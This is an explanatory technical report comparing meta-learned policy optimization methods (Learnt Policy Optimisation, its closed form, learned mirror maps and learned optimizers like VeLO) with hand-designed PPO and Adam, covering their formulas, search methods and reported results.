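# Meta-learned policy optimization compared with hand-designed PPO: practical impact

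## What PPO and Adam do, and which parts can be learned

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it trains an agent by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It is still widely used. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular algorithms of its type, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses PPO's formula as background for work on training language models. PPO usually runs with Adam, a general-purpose optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014) described in *Adam*. An optimizer updates a neural network's parameters using gradients, which give the direction in which a score rises or falls. Adam is still one of the most common optimizers in deep learning, according to *Gradient Descent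 Algorithm Survey* (2025).

People designed PPO and Adam by hand, using theory, intuition and experiment. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to automate some of that design through meta-learning. A neural network replaces one of the hand-written formulas, and a search over many training runs adjusts the network until agents that learn with it score higher. How much this has helped in practice depends on what the formulas do and how good they already are.

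### The quantities involved

At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given step on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

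The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then follows the policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a walking robot can expect a return of 10 from its current posture and 12 after bending its left knee, then bending the knee has an advantage of 2. Nobody can compute these expectations exactly in a large problem, so algorithms like PPO maintain two neural networks, one for the policy and one that predicts values (*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, 2020).

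The simplest way to use advantages is to make good actions more probable and bad ones less so, with one gradient step for each batch of experience. The agent then discards the batch because it came from the policy before the update, which wastes data. Taking many steps on the same batch would get more use out of it, but Schulman and colleagues report that this often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), put a hard limit on the change but required more complicated mathematics. PPO was meant to get the same stability from ordinary gradient steps.

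It does so by watching the probability ratio:

r = (new policy's probability of the action) / (old policy's probability of the action)

A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.5 means that the action has become half as likely again.

### One iteration of PPO

1. Several copies of the agent, called actors, run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record their states, actions and rewards. This policy is now the "old" one.
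2. For each recorded step the algorithm estimates the advantage. It begins with the gap between what happened and what the value network predicted, δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where Rₜ is the reward. It then adds the gaps from later steps with shrinking weights: Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … A setting λ between 0 and 1 decides how fast the weights shrink.
3. The algorithm splits the records into minibatches and takes one optimizer step on each to raise the objective below. One pass over all the records is an epoch, and PPO makes several.
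4. The agent discards the data, and the updated policy becomes the old policy of the next iteration.

The objective in step 3 is the part that made PPO distinctive:

L = average of min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

The clip function leaves r unchanged between 1−ε and 1+ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that interval. With ε = 0.2 and an action with advantage 1, the objective rises as r increases from 1 to 1.2. Beyond 1.2 it is flat, so the gradient is zero and no longer pushes the action's probability up. For an action with advantage −1, the objective is flat when r is below 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If an action with advantage −1 has become more likely, say r = 1.5, the objective keeps the unclipped value of −1.5, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

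PPO's full objective also subtracts the value network's squared prediction error and may add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on policy change, the average was −0.39, because training on one task ended far worse than it began. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The best alternative, a penalty on the statistical distance between the old and new policies, scored 0.74. Limiting policy change therefore mattered much more than the method used to limit it. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score more than replacing the clip with the best penalty did, though even that comparison is uncertain with only 21 runs behind each average.

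### Adam, and the settings people tune

PPO's objective yields a gradient g for every parameter, and Adam decides how far each parameter moves. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them at step t:

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Then it changes the parameter:

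θ ← θ − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ϵ)

Here α is the learning rate, and ϵ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to PPO's clip range. Adam minimises, so PPO passes it the negative of the PPO objective. Kingma and Ba suggest the defaults α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ϵ = 10⁻⁸.

Adam changes each parameter by about α·m̂/√v̂, where m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the gradient and its square. When a parameter's gradient keeps pointing the same way, m̂ and √v̂ are about equal in size and the step is about α. When the gradient flips back and forth, m̂ shrinks towards zero and so does the step. Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change the step, because the factor cancels. Kingma and Ba liken the result to a trust region around the current parameters, with α roughly setting its size. In PPO with Adam, the clip restrains changes in action probabilities and Adam restrains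 changes in parameters, but neither puts a firm limit on how much the policy changes.

Both leave numbers for a person to choose. Schulman and colleagues used quite different ones for their simulated robots and for Atari video games:

| Setting | What it controls | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (α) | Size of Adam's steps | 0.0003 | 0.00025, falling to 0 |
| Clip range (ε) | Where the incentive to change r stops | 0.2 | 0.1, falling to 0 |
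| Epochs | Passes over each batch | 10 | 3 |
| Minibatch size | Records per optimizer step | 64 | 256 |
| Steps per actor | Experience gathered per iteration | 2,048 | 128 |
| Entropy bonus | Weight on keeping actions random | none | 0.01 |

Together, these choices determine how many Adam steps PPO takes per iteration. With the Atari settings, eight actors gather 1,024 records, which are split into four minibatches and used for three epochs, giving 12 steps. With the robot settings, a single actor gathers 2,048 records, giving 320 steps. Any comparison with "PPO" is a comparison with PPO at particular settings and in a particular implementation, whose details also matter.

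### Clipping as one choice of penalty

For some years, the justification for the clip was its resemblance to TRPO. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) gave a different justification in *Mirror Learning*. In their framework, each update picks the policy that maximises expected advantage minus a penalty called the drift, within some neighbourhood of the old policy. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the drift is a soft constraint, which lowers the objective, while the neighbourhood is a hard constraint, which rules policies out. A valid drift function must never be negative, and both its value and its gradient must be zero where the new policy equals the old one. Any algorithm of this form that carries out the maximisation exactly never lowers the expected return and converges to an optimal policy. Researchers still use the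 framework for such proofs, as in *SeeUPO* (2026).

PPO fits the template, and a few lines of algebra show how. Write clip(r) for clip(r, 1±ε). Adding and subtracting r·A gives

min( r·A, clip(r)·A ) = r·A − max( 0, r·A − clip(r)·A )

The function that returns a number if it is positive and zero otherwise goes by the name ReLU, so the right-hand side is

r·A − ReLU( (r − clip(r, 1±ε)) · A )

The average of r·A over the old policy's actions equals the expected advantage under the new policy, because the ratio corrects for how often each policy takes each action. The remaining term, the drift, is never negative because it is the output of a ReLU. While r stays between 1−ε and 1+ε, the clip does nothing, so the drift is zero and flat, as the conditions at r = 1 require. With ε = 0.2, A = 1 and r = 1.5, the drift is 0.3, and subtracting it from r·A = 1.5 gives 1.2, the value of the clipped objective.

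In the same example, once the ratio r passes the threshold, the drift grows exactly as fast as the advantage term, so it cancels any further gain but doesn't pull r back. All the records share one network, so a step on one minibatch can move the ratios of other records well outside the interval. Kuba and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 which found that PPO exceeds its supposed limits on update size.

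The theorem is only a limited guide to practice. It covers exact maximisation, while real agents take a few noisy gradient steps on sampled data, and the paper's experiments used three toy problems with one run each. It also gives every valid drift function the same guarantee, so it cannot be used to rank them. PPO's drift is one of infinitely many permitted functions, and the theory gives no reason to think it is the best, so an automated search might find a better one.

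### How a machine searches for an algorithm

Meta-training has two loops. In the inner loop, or inner run, a fresh agent trains under a candidate algorithm whose behaviour depends on parameters φ, typically the weights of a small neural network. The outer loop scores the result and adjusts φ. The agent's own parameters θ are reset for each new agent, but φ carries over, so the outer loop's adjustments accumulate.

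Researchers still have to define the score. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) uses the agent's expected return at the end of training. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead adds up all the reward an agent collects over its lifetime, which favours algorithms that learn early. With either score, there are two common ways to find the direction in which the outer loop should change φ.

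Evolution strategies treat the inner run as a black box. The search draws random perturbations z₁ to zₙ, trains an agent with each perturbed algorithm φ + σzᵢ (σ sets the size of the perturbations), and records the scores F. It then moves φ along

(1 / nσ) · Σ F(φ + σzᵢ) · zᵢ

which is a sum of the perturbations with each weighted by its score. In practice researchers test perturbations in opposite pairs to reduce noise. If adding z produces agents that score 100 and subtracting z produces agents that score 80, the search moves φ towards z. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to policies, not algorithms, and spread the work over as many as 1,440 parallel workers, which had to exchange little more than their scores. The length of the inner run does not matter to the mathematics. The expense is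 plain, however: every perturbation costs a complete training run and yields a single number. The method also resembles estimating a slope by trial steps in random directions, which suggests that it scales poorly as φ grows, although Salimans and colleagues argue that what counts is the difficulty of the problem and not the raw number of parameters.

A meta-gradient gets its direction from calculus. Most update rules are differentiable, so one can ask how a small change in φ would have altered the agent's new parameters θ′, and how those would have altered its later performance J. The chain rule multiplies the two:

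dJ/dφ = dJ/dθ′ · dθ′/dφ

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, updated the agent on one sample of experience, evaluated the updated agent on the next, and used the result to adjust settings such as the discount factor during training. This set a record at the time on 57 Atari games. Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, went further by using a neural network to produce the agent's learning target. They kept the network's parameters, φ, fixed for several agent updates before each meta-gradient.

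A meta-gradient carries information about every component of φ at once, so it suits large networks. However, *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that differentiating through a long inner run takes an infeasible amount of memory, and that the gradients tend to vanish or explode. Most researchers therefore differentiate through only one or a few updates. This biases the search toward what helps soon, so it can miss what helps by the end of training. Evolution strategies avoid this bias by spending the compute to evaluate whole runs. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to earlier work in which evolution often found the better algorithms, but the choice between the two methods depends a good deal on what φ describes.

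### The three parts a machine can learn

The narrowest option is to learn only the drift function. A small network takes r and A and returns a penalty, and the rest of PPO stays the same. The main example is Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), from Lu and colleagues. If the designers build the drift conditions into the network, the mirror learning guarantee holds for any drift function the search finds.

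The optimizer can also be learned. A learned optimizer replaces Adam and maps gradients, running averages and perhaps other signals to parameter changes. PPO's objective can stay the same, but Adam's rough limit on step size is lost unless the designer adds it back.

The most ambitious approach is to learn the whole update rule. The search then determines both what the agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions, so even the value function becomes optional. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes one such attempt. DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind present on the project page *disco rl*, is a much larger one.

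Learning more of the algorithm leaves more room for improvement, but the search also has more to rediscover before it matches the hand-written version. The parts also interact. Lu and colleagues observe that the learning rate and the number of gradient steps together limit how far PPO's parameters can move in one iteration, so they act as an implicit neighbourhood. Changing the optimizer may therefore change the best clip range.

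### What displacement would mean

A higher score in a paper is weak evidence that a learned method has replaced PPO or Adam. Four tests provide better evidence, and a method may pass only some of them.

The learned method needs to outperform PPO after both have been tuned with equal effort, on the same tasks and with the same amount of experience. In the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, changing only the clip range moved PPO's score by 0.12 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, so an advantage of that size over a carelessly tuned PPO could come entirely from tuning. The performance measure also needs to be chosen in advance, because it can change which method wins. On 49 Atari games, PPO beat ACER, a more complicated method, by 30 games to 18 on average reward over the whole of training, but lost by 19 to 28 on reward at the end.

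Any improvement from meta-learning should justify the meta-training, any extra computation each time someone uses the result, and the labour of making it work. A search that seems excessive for one project may be worthwhile if thousands of people reuse what it found.

The gains should appear on tasks people care about. In-distribution results, measured on the environments used for meta-training, are weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform on a new problem, because the search may have fitted it to those environments. Out-of-distribution results, measured on environments not used in the search, are stronger evidence. But those environments are often small games or simulated robots, which are quite different from a real robot or a language model.

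Finally, people should use a learned method in practice. Evidence of adoption takes time to appear and is somewhat biased against new methods, because PPO and Adam are already in software libraries and engineers have years of experience with how they fail. A good method could go unused for a while. But if a learned method is still unused years after its code is public, the most likely explanation is that it fails one of the other tests for the people who might have adopted it.

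## Learned drift functions against PPO's clipping

Lu and colleagues built Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO) from an existing PPO implementation. They kept its policy network and training settings and replaced only the drift function with a small neural network, which they meta-trained with evolution strategies. Comparing LPO with PPO is therefore a clean test of whether a search can improve on clipping, PPO's distinctive feature.

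### A network that is always a valid drift function

A valid drift function must never be negative, and its value and slope must both be zero at r = 1. A neural network with arbitrary weights does not meet these conditions, so Lu and colleagues built them into the architecture. The mirror learning theorem therefore applies to every set of weights that could come up in the search.

For each recorded action the network receives eight numbers, all computed from the probability ratio r and the advantage A:

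(1−r), (1−r)², (1−r)A, (1−r)²A, log r, (log r)², A·log r, A·(log r)²

Every one of them is zero when r = 1. They feed a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the network has no bias terms, the constants that networks usually add to each unit's input. Without biases, a network whose inputs are all zero returns zero. A slightly shifted ReLU follows:

drift = ReLU(output − ξ), with ξ = 0.000001

The ReLU prevents the drift from being negative, and the shift by ξ makes its slope zero at r = 1. Very close to r = 1, the output before the shift is smaller than ξ, so the drift is exactly zero on both sides of that point.

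The function takes the advantage after it has been rescaled within each batch, so its typical size is about 1 whatever the task's rewards. Lu and colleagues left out other inputs, such as training progress, because many of these vary too much between tasks and because more inputs would have made the learned function hard to interpret. With only r and A as inputs, the whole function can be shown in a two-dimensional plot. The exact list of transformations mattered little, since the learned function still performed well in shorter searches that used different ones.

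### Starting from PPO and starting from scratch

In the main version, PPO's own drift sits inside the formula:

drift = ReLU( network(r, A) − ξ + ReLU( (r − clip(r, 1±ε))·A ) )

The network learns a correction to PPO's drift function. At the start of the search this correction is small, so an agent learns much as it would under PPO. The algorithm that the search produced scored higher than PPO, so PPO's clipping is not optimal, at least for the simulated tasks, settings and training length in these experiments.

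The evidence that a learned drift function improves on PPO's clipping comes from the returns of new agents trained with it, especially on tasks that weren't used in the search. A change in the function during the search doesn't show improvement, because a noisy search would change it even if there were nothing better to find. Failing to find a better function would have been only weak evidence for clipping, since evolution strategies move in small steps and could miss a better function with a very different shape.

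Lu and colleagues ran the search on Brax, a physics simulator that uses GPUs and similar chips to train an agent within minutes. They meta-trained LPO on one Brax task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Drift functions they trained on other Brax tasks generally had similar features, so Ant is less likely to have been a lucky choice.

A second version, LPO-Zero, was learned without help from PPO's formula. It did clearly worse than LPO, even though it had a wider hidden layer and learned from a mixture of several Brax tasks. It also used 350 accelerator chips for two days, while LPO used four GPUs for the same time. LPO-Zero's scores were still rising when the search stopped, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

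LPO-Zero rediscovered half of PPO's clip. Its drift function removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a certain ratio, but only for negative advantages. Since the search was given no information about PPO, this suggests that the clip is a sensible idea and not just a historical accident. But the comparison with LPO also shows how much the search depends on human work, because the most successful drift function in the study is a modification of one that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

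### What the search changed

LPO differs from PPO in the slope of its objective with respect to r. A gradient step raises the action's probability where the slope is positive and lowers it where the slope is negative. PPO's slope is A up to the clip threshold and zero beyond it.

For actions with a negative advantage, LPO's slope turns positive once r has fallen below roughly 1−ε, which restores some probability to an action that has lost too much. PPO has no such correction. Lu and colleagues call this learned feature rollback, after an idea that Wang, He and Tan had already proposed in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020).

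For actions with a positive advantage, the slope shrinks gradually as r rises, whereas PPO's drops to zero at 1+ε. The slope shrinks faster when the advantage is very large. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism. It is optimistic because the incentive continues past PPO's threshold, and cautious because the most extreme advantages may only reflect errors in the value network.

LPO also developed sharp spikes in the slope near r = 1, when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. Adding these spikes to a hand-written version did not improve it, so Lu and colleagues think the spikes are mostly a side effect of the network's structure.

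### The closed form

Having read these features off the map, Lu and colleagues wrote a formula that reproduces them without any network. They named it Discovered Policy Optimisation:

- for A ≥ 0, drift = ReLU( (r−1)A − α·tanh( (r−1)A / α ) )
- for A < 0, drift = ReLU( A·log r − β·tanh( A·log r / β ) )

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. They chose the two constants to imitate LPO and did not tune them for performance.

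Both lines have the form x − c·tanh(x/c). For small positive x, this is close to x³/(3c²), so the drift begins gently. For large x, the tanh levels off at 1 and the drift approaches x − c, which grows as fast as x. When an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, x is negative and the ReLU returns zero, so the full corrective gradient remains, as in PPO.

The logarithm in the second line produces the rollback. When the advantage is positive, x = (r−1)A has the same slope in r as the advantage term r·A, so at full strength, the drift exactly cancels the incentive. When the advantage is negative, x = A·log r has slope A/r, which is larger in magnitude than A for r below 1, so the drift can more than cancel the incentive and reverse the sign of the net slope.

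Subtracting the slope of the drift from A gives the slope of the whole objective:

- for A ≥ 0 and r > 1, slope = A·(1 − tanh²( (r−1)A / 2 ))
- for A < 0 and r < 1, slope = A − (A/r)·tanh²( A·log r / 0.6 )

If an action has A = 1 and its ratio has reached 1.3, PPO with a clip range of ε = 0.2 has a slope of zero because 1.3 is above 1.2. In the discovered form, (r−1)A/2 is 0.15 and its squared tanh is about 0.02, so the slope is about 0.98, close to the 1 it would be with no limit.

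When A = −1 and r = 0.5, PPO's slope is again zero because 0.5 is below 0.8. In the discovered form, A·log r is 0.69, dividing by 0.6 gives 1.16, and the squared tanh is about 0.67. The slope is −1 + 0.67/0.5, or about +0.34, so the next gradient step moves the action's probability back up.

The same formulas give the slope at other points:

| Advantage (A) | Ratio (r) | PPO's slope, ε = 0.2 | Slope in the discovered form |
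|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0 | +2.10 |

The learned drift function limits the effect of extreme advantage estimates. When the ratio has doubled, an action with advantage 3 gets a weaker push than one with advantage 1. Similarly, for negative advantages, the slope changes sign at a ratio of about 0.56 when A = −1 and about 0.70 when A = −2. Within one iteration, an action that looked very bad therefore keeps more of its old probability than one that looked moderately bad.

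The discovered drift function lets action probabilities rise much further than PPO does and fall somewhat further, but it then pushes back with increasing force where PPO applies none. It also has no clip range to tune.

### The effect on exploration

A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over actions. In ten runs on Ant, entropy fell during training under all three algorithms, but it stayed significantly higher under LPO and the closed form than under PPO. Neither learned version needed a larger entropy bonus for this.

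The discovered drift function keeps rare actions available for longer than PPO's clipping does. Take an action with a 1% probability. After a disappointing outcome (A = −1), updates on other records may push that probability towards zero under PPO, and the agent gets no further evidence about an action it never takes. The discovered function starts to resist the decrease at about 0.56%. After a good outcome (A = 1), PPO's incentive to raise the probability ends at 1.2%, while the discovered function still has most of its incentive at 2%. If the action is already dominant, this stronger incentive can have the opposite effect, because raising the action's probability further makes the policy less random.

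LPO's higher entropy may explain its higher scores, but the comparison doesn't establish that. A useful control would be a PPO agent with its entropy bonus raised until its entropy matched LPO's. If that agent did as well as LPO, most of the benefit could have come from tuning PPO's existing entropy bonus.

### Results in Brax and MinAtar

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and the closed form on eight Brax tasks (Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Fetch, Grasp, Reacher and a robot arm called ur5e), with ten runs of each. LPO's meta-training used only one of these tasks. Both new algorithms beat PPO on most of the tasks, and their results varied less from run to run. The closed form did as well as LPO, the network it approximates.

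All three algorithms used the settings that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO, plus rescaled advantages, which also helped PPO on most tasks. Reusing PPO's settings favours PPO, although meta-training had fitted LPO's drift function to the settings for Ant, the only task used in meta-training. Other tasks have different settings, such as the number of epochs and the length of training, so LPO's success on them is evidence that it does not depend on one particular combination.

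The second set of tests used MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. These differ from Ant more than the other Brax tasks do, because the agent sees a small image and chooses between a few discrete actions. Lu and colleagues tuned PPO on four games (Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders), used the same settings for LPO and the closed form, and again ran each algorithm ten times. They report that both outperformed PPO here as well, even though LPO's drift function was meta-trained only on Ant's walking robot.

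Lu and colleagues' learning curves for each task support the claim that LPO does better than PPO on most of these tasks. The size of the gains is harder to judge because the paper gives no table of final scores or average across tasks. The 2017 experiments with simulated robots had suggested that the exact form of the limit hardly matters, but LPO's results are evidence that it matters more than that, at least in Brax.

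The closed form is the more important result for practical use. A neural network inside the objective is awkward to maintain, and few engineers would trust one they cannot inspect. The closed form adds a few lines of code to an existing PPO implementation and needs no meta-training by the user. Lu and colleagues wrote, in an entry to a competition for machine-made results that rival human ones, that it or a future variant could plausibly become the next standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

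### A port that did not work well

To become the next standard, an algorithm has to work in other people's code. *DPO Rebuttal*, the authors' draft reply to reviewers of their Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO) paper, describes one early attempt. A reviewer had asked for experiments in other domains where PPO is known to work. The authors rewrote the closed form in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, and tested it in MuJoCo, the physics simulator in which Schulman and colleagues first tested PPO. It "did not work that well" with PPO's hyperparameters.

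The researchers said more tuning might have improved the result, but they thought meta-training had probably produced an algorithm suited to one implementation and one simulator. They added that Brax's version of PPO also works poorly in MuJoCo. That comparison is only partly fair, because people have found settings with which PPO works well in MuJoCo, and nobody had yet looked for such settings for the closed form. The trial therefore doesn't show how a tuned version would perform, but it counts against the idea that one can swap the formula into any PPO program and expect better scores.

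The slopes suggest one way the settings could matter. For positive advantages, the discovered form hardly restrains the ratio until it has grown a great deal, so limiting that growth depends more on the learning rate and the number of gradient steps. Each iteration of LPO's meta-training had four epochs of 32 minibatches, or 128 optimizer steps, while the robot settings of Schulman and colleagues give 320. If the port used similar settings, ratios had many more steps in which to grow too large than they had in Brax. This is a conjecture, and *DPO Rebuttal* lists neither the settings nor the scores of the MuJoCo trial.

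The document is also unfinished. One answer is a note asking a co-author to fill it in, and another breaks off mid-sentence, so the reviewers may have received a different reply. The published paper warns in general terms that the method could overfit to code-level details of Brax's PPO, but it does not mention the MuJoCo trial. The competition entry describes the Brax environments as very similar by design to the MuJoCo ones. If they are, the failure of the port is more reason to suspect that small implementation details decide whether the closed form helps.

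### A drift function that changes during training

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that no single drift function is best for a whole training run. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) kept the eight original inputs to LPO's network and added a copy of each multiplied by n/N, the fraction of training completed. All sixteen inputs are zero at r = 1, so the drift conditions still hold.

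The time-aware version of LPO and plain LPO were both meta-trained only on MinAtar's Space Invaders, then tested against PPO on the MinAtar and Brax suites. The time-aware version significantly outperformed both PPO and plain LPO on a wide range of tasks. The paper does not make a comparable claim for plain LPO over PPO. Each result comes from only three runs. One of the listed settings also differed between the methods (8.0 for LPO and 0.5 for PPO), so the comparison with PPO does not quite isolate the effect of the drift function.

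Under the learned schedule, the drift function starts out resembling the original LPO. It applies rollback to negative advantages, leaves positive ones unclipped and generally pushes entropy up. By the end of training, the two treatments have swapped and the function pushes entropy down. In effect, the agent explores early in training and later exploits what it has found.

PPO's Atari settings already include a cruder, hand-made schedule in which the clip range and learning rate both fall to zero. This schedule also limits changes to the policy late in training, but it treats good and bad actions alike. A PPO baseline with a well-tuned schedule would show how much of the time-aware version's gain comes from having any schedule and how much from the one the search found.

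The time-aware version often overtook PPO only towards the end of a run. This is to be expected, since the search scores agents by their final return, and reward lost earlier in the run does not affect that score. Someone who may have to stop training early, or whose agent has to perform while it learns, would benefit less.

### Evolving the measure of distance

LPO's penalty depends only on the probability ratio r and the advantage A. If two actions have the same advantage, LPO treats a rise in probability from 1% to 2% exactly like a rise from 40% to 80%, because both ratios are 2. A learned penalty based on the probabilities themselves can distinguish between them.

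Alfano, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mirror Maps in Policy Mirror Descent*, searched for penalties of this kind. They start from a mirror map, a convex function h of the policy's action probabilities, and derive a distance from it:

D(new, old) = h(new) − h(old) − ∇h(old)·(new − old)

This is the gap between h and its tangent at the old policy. Because h is convex, the gap is never negative, and its value and gradient are both zero where the two policies are the same, so it meets the conditions for a drift function. Each update maximises the expected value of the agent's actions minus this gap. The usual choice for h is the negative entropy, which turns D into the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRPO limits. Alfano and colleagues represented h with a neural network or, on larger problems, a simple piecewise linear curve, and used evolution strategies to find the h that produced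 the best final policy.

The first experiments were in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect rewards. The learned map beat the default, negative entropy, in every configuration tested, including five that were not used in the search. Squared distance, a hand-written alternative, also beat negative entropy and came second every time, so part of the improvement was possible without a learned map.

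The researchers could also check the theory in the grid worlds, where they could calculate an agent's true values exactly. The standard guarantee for this family of algorithms includes an error term that grows when the agent misjudges the values of its actions. The learned map reached the highest return even though its value estimates had the largest errors, which by that term should have made it do worst. The results better matched the theory's link between small policy changes and steady improvement, since the learned map produced the smallest early changes and the fewest setbacks.

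On five larger tasks Alfano and colleagues learned one map per task and then tried every map on every task, averaging 100 runs for each combination. Higher scores are better, including for Acrobot, where they are negative:

| Task | Negative entropy | Map learned on this task | Maps learned on the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −105.6 | −88.5 | −103.6 to −78.3 |
| CartPole | 359.1 | 499.9 | 457.5 to 490.9 |
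| Asterix | 17.8 | 30.2 | 3.2 to 27.3 |
| Freeway | 53.7 | 58.2 | 22.3 to 58.6 |
| Space Invaders | 81.8 | 170.2 | 100.1 to 144.0 |

A map learned on the task itself always beat the negative entropy, and on Space Invaders it doubled the score. Maps learned on a different task won in 16 of 20 cases, but some of the losses were severe. On Asterix, the map learned on Freeway scored 3.2, against 17.8 for the negative entropy. An engineer who used a learned map on a new task would probably do better than with the default, but with some risk of doing far worse. On simulated robots, a map learned on a hopping robot also beat the negative entropy on two other robots, with eight runs each.

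None of these results shows that a learned map beats PPO, because the baseline throughout was the negative entropy, not PPO's clip. Alfano and colleagues did tune the other settings for the negative entropy, which makes their comparison with it demanding.

LPO keeps some probability on actions that appear bad, whereas on the five tasks in the table the learned maps cut the probability of the worst actions to exactly zero early on, which the negative entropy never does. Alfano and colleagues suggest that this avoids wasting experience, but acknowledge that it could leave too little exploration on harder problems. Two searches by overlapping groups thus produced opposite treatments of bad actions, and each beat its own baseline. The better treatment probably depends on the tasks and the rest of the algorithm, which is a reason for caution about any drift function learned from a few simulated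 environments.

### Follow-up since 2025

*Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) extends the search for mirror maps to language model training, again using evolution strategies. It scores each candidate by measures such as accuracy on math problems or the share of programs that pass their tests.

No independent group appears to have published a comparison of LPO or its closed form, Discovered Policy Optimisation, with a well-tuned PPO, although the formula was published four years ago and takes minutes to implement. The studies by Jackson and colleagues, Alfano and colleagues, and Goldie and colleagues, who used LPO's network as a test case for comparing search methods, all share at least one author with the original study.

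Researchers are still proposing replacements for the clip. In November 2026, *Ordered Policy Optimization* introduced one that controls the most extreme probability ratios in a batch. The paper's Atari experiments, with three runs per game, compare this method with PPO and another recent variant, SPO, but not with any learned drift function.

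## Learned optimizers against tuned Adam

LPO still relies on Adam, an optimizer from supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Reinforcement learning breaks several of the assumptions behind Adam, so there is good reason to look for a replacement.

### What the network receives and returns

A learned optimizer is usually a very small network that runs separately for every parameter of the agent. If the agent has 10,000 parameters, the network runs 10,000 times per step. Its weights φ are the same each time, but each parameter has its own inputs z, such as its gradient, and its own memory h of earlier steps. The network returns a change to the parameter and an updated memory:

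(Δθ, h′) = U(z, h; φ)

Lan, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* that hand-designed optimizers have the same form as learned ones. Adam's memory is its two running averages and the step count, and it has no parameters φ to learn. A flexible enough network could imitate Adam, so a perfect search over φ would find an optimizer that does at least as well as Adam on the training tasks.

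In practice, the search for φ is far from perfect, and a learned optimizer has no equivalent of LPO's built-in drift conditions. A bad φ can make an agent's parameters grow until the program fails. When Lan and colleagues meta-trained STAR, an earlier design, on the Humanoid task, more than 80% of the settings they tried ended in numerical errors.

### Why supervised learning is poor preparation

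PPO collects a new batch in every iteration and recomputes its advantages and value targets, so the optimizer faces a slightly different problem each time. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how Adam responds to a sudden change. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been steady and then becomes many times larger. With the default settings, Adam's average of the gradient immediately gives the new value a weight of 0.1, but its average of the squared gradient gives the new square a weight of only 0.001. The step is the first average divided by the square root of the second, so it jumps to 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times its normal size, and peaks at about 6.6 times after a dozen steps.

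The gradients are also noisier. The correct label for a picture of a handwritten 2 never changes, but an agent's value targets depend on its own inaccurate predictions and on chance events in the environment. Lan and colleagues describe a vicious spiral in meta-training, in which a poor optimizer produces a poor agent, which collects poor data, which gives the search little information about how to improve the optimizer.

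Networks that train for a long time on changing targets can lose some of their ability to learn, which researchers call plasticity loss. One symptom is dormant neurons. A neuron's dormancy score is the average size of its output divided by the average for its layer. A ReLU neuron with a score of zero outputs nothing, so no gradient passes through it and it generally stays dormant. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* that a learned optimizer needs inputs that reveal such problems, and that adding reinforcement learning tasks to the meta-training of a standard design would not be enough.

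### VeLO outside its training distribution

VeLO is the largest attempt at a general-purpose learned optimizer. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train it on many kinds of supervised task. On a suite of 83 such tasks, it beat every optimizer for which they tuned only the learning rate, including Adam.

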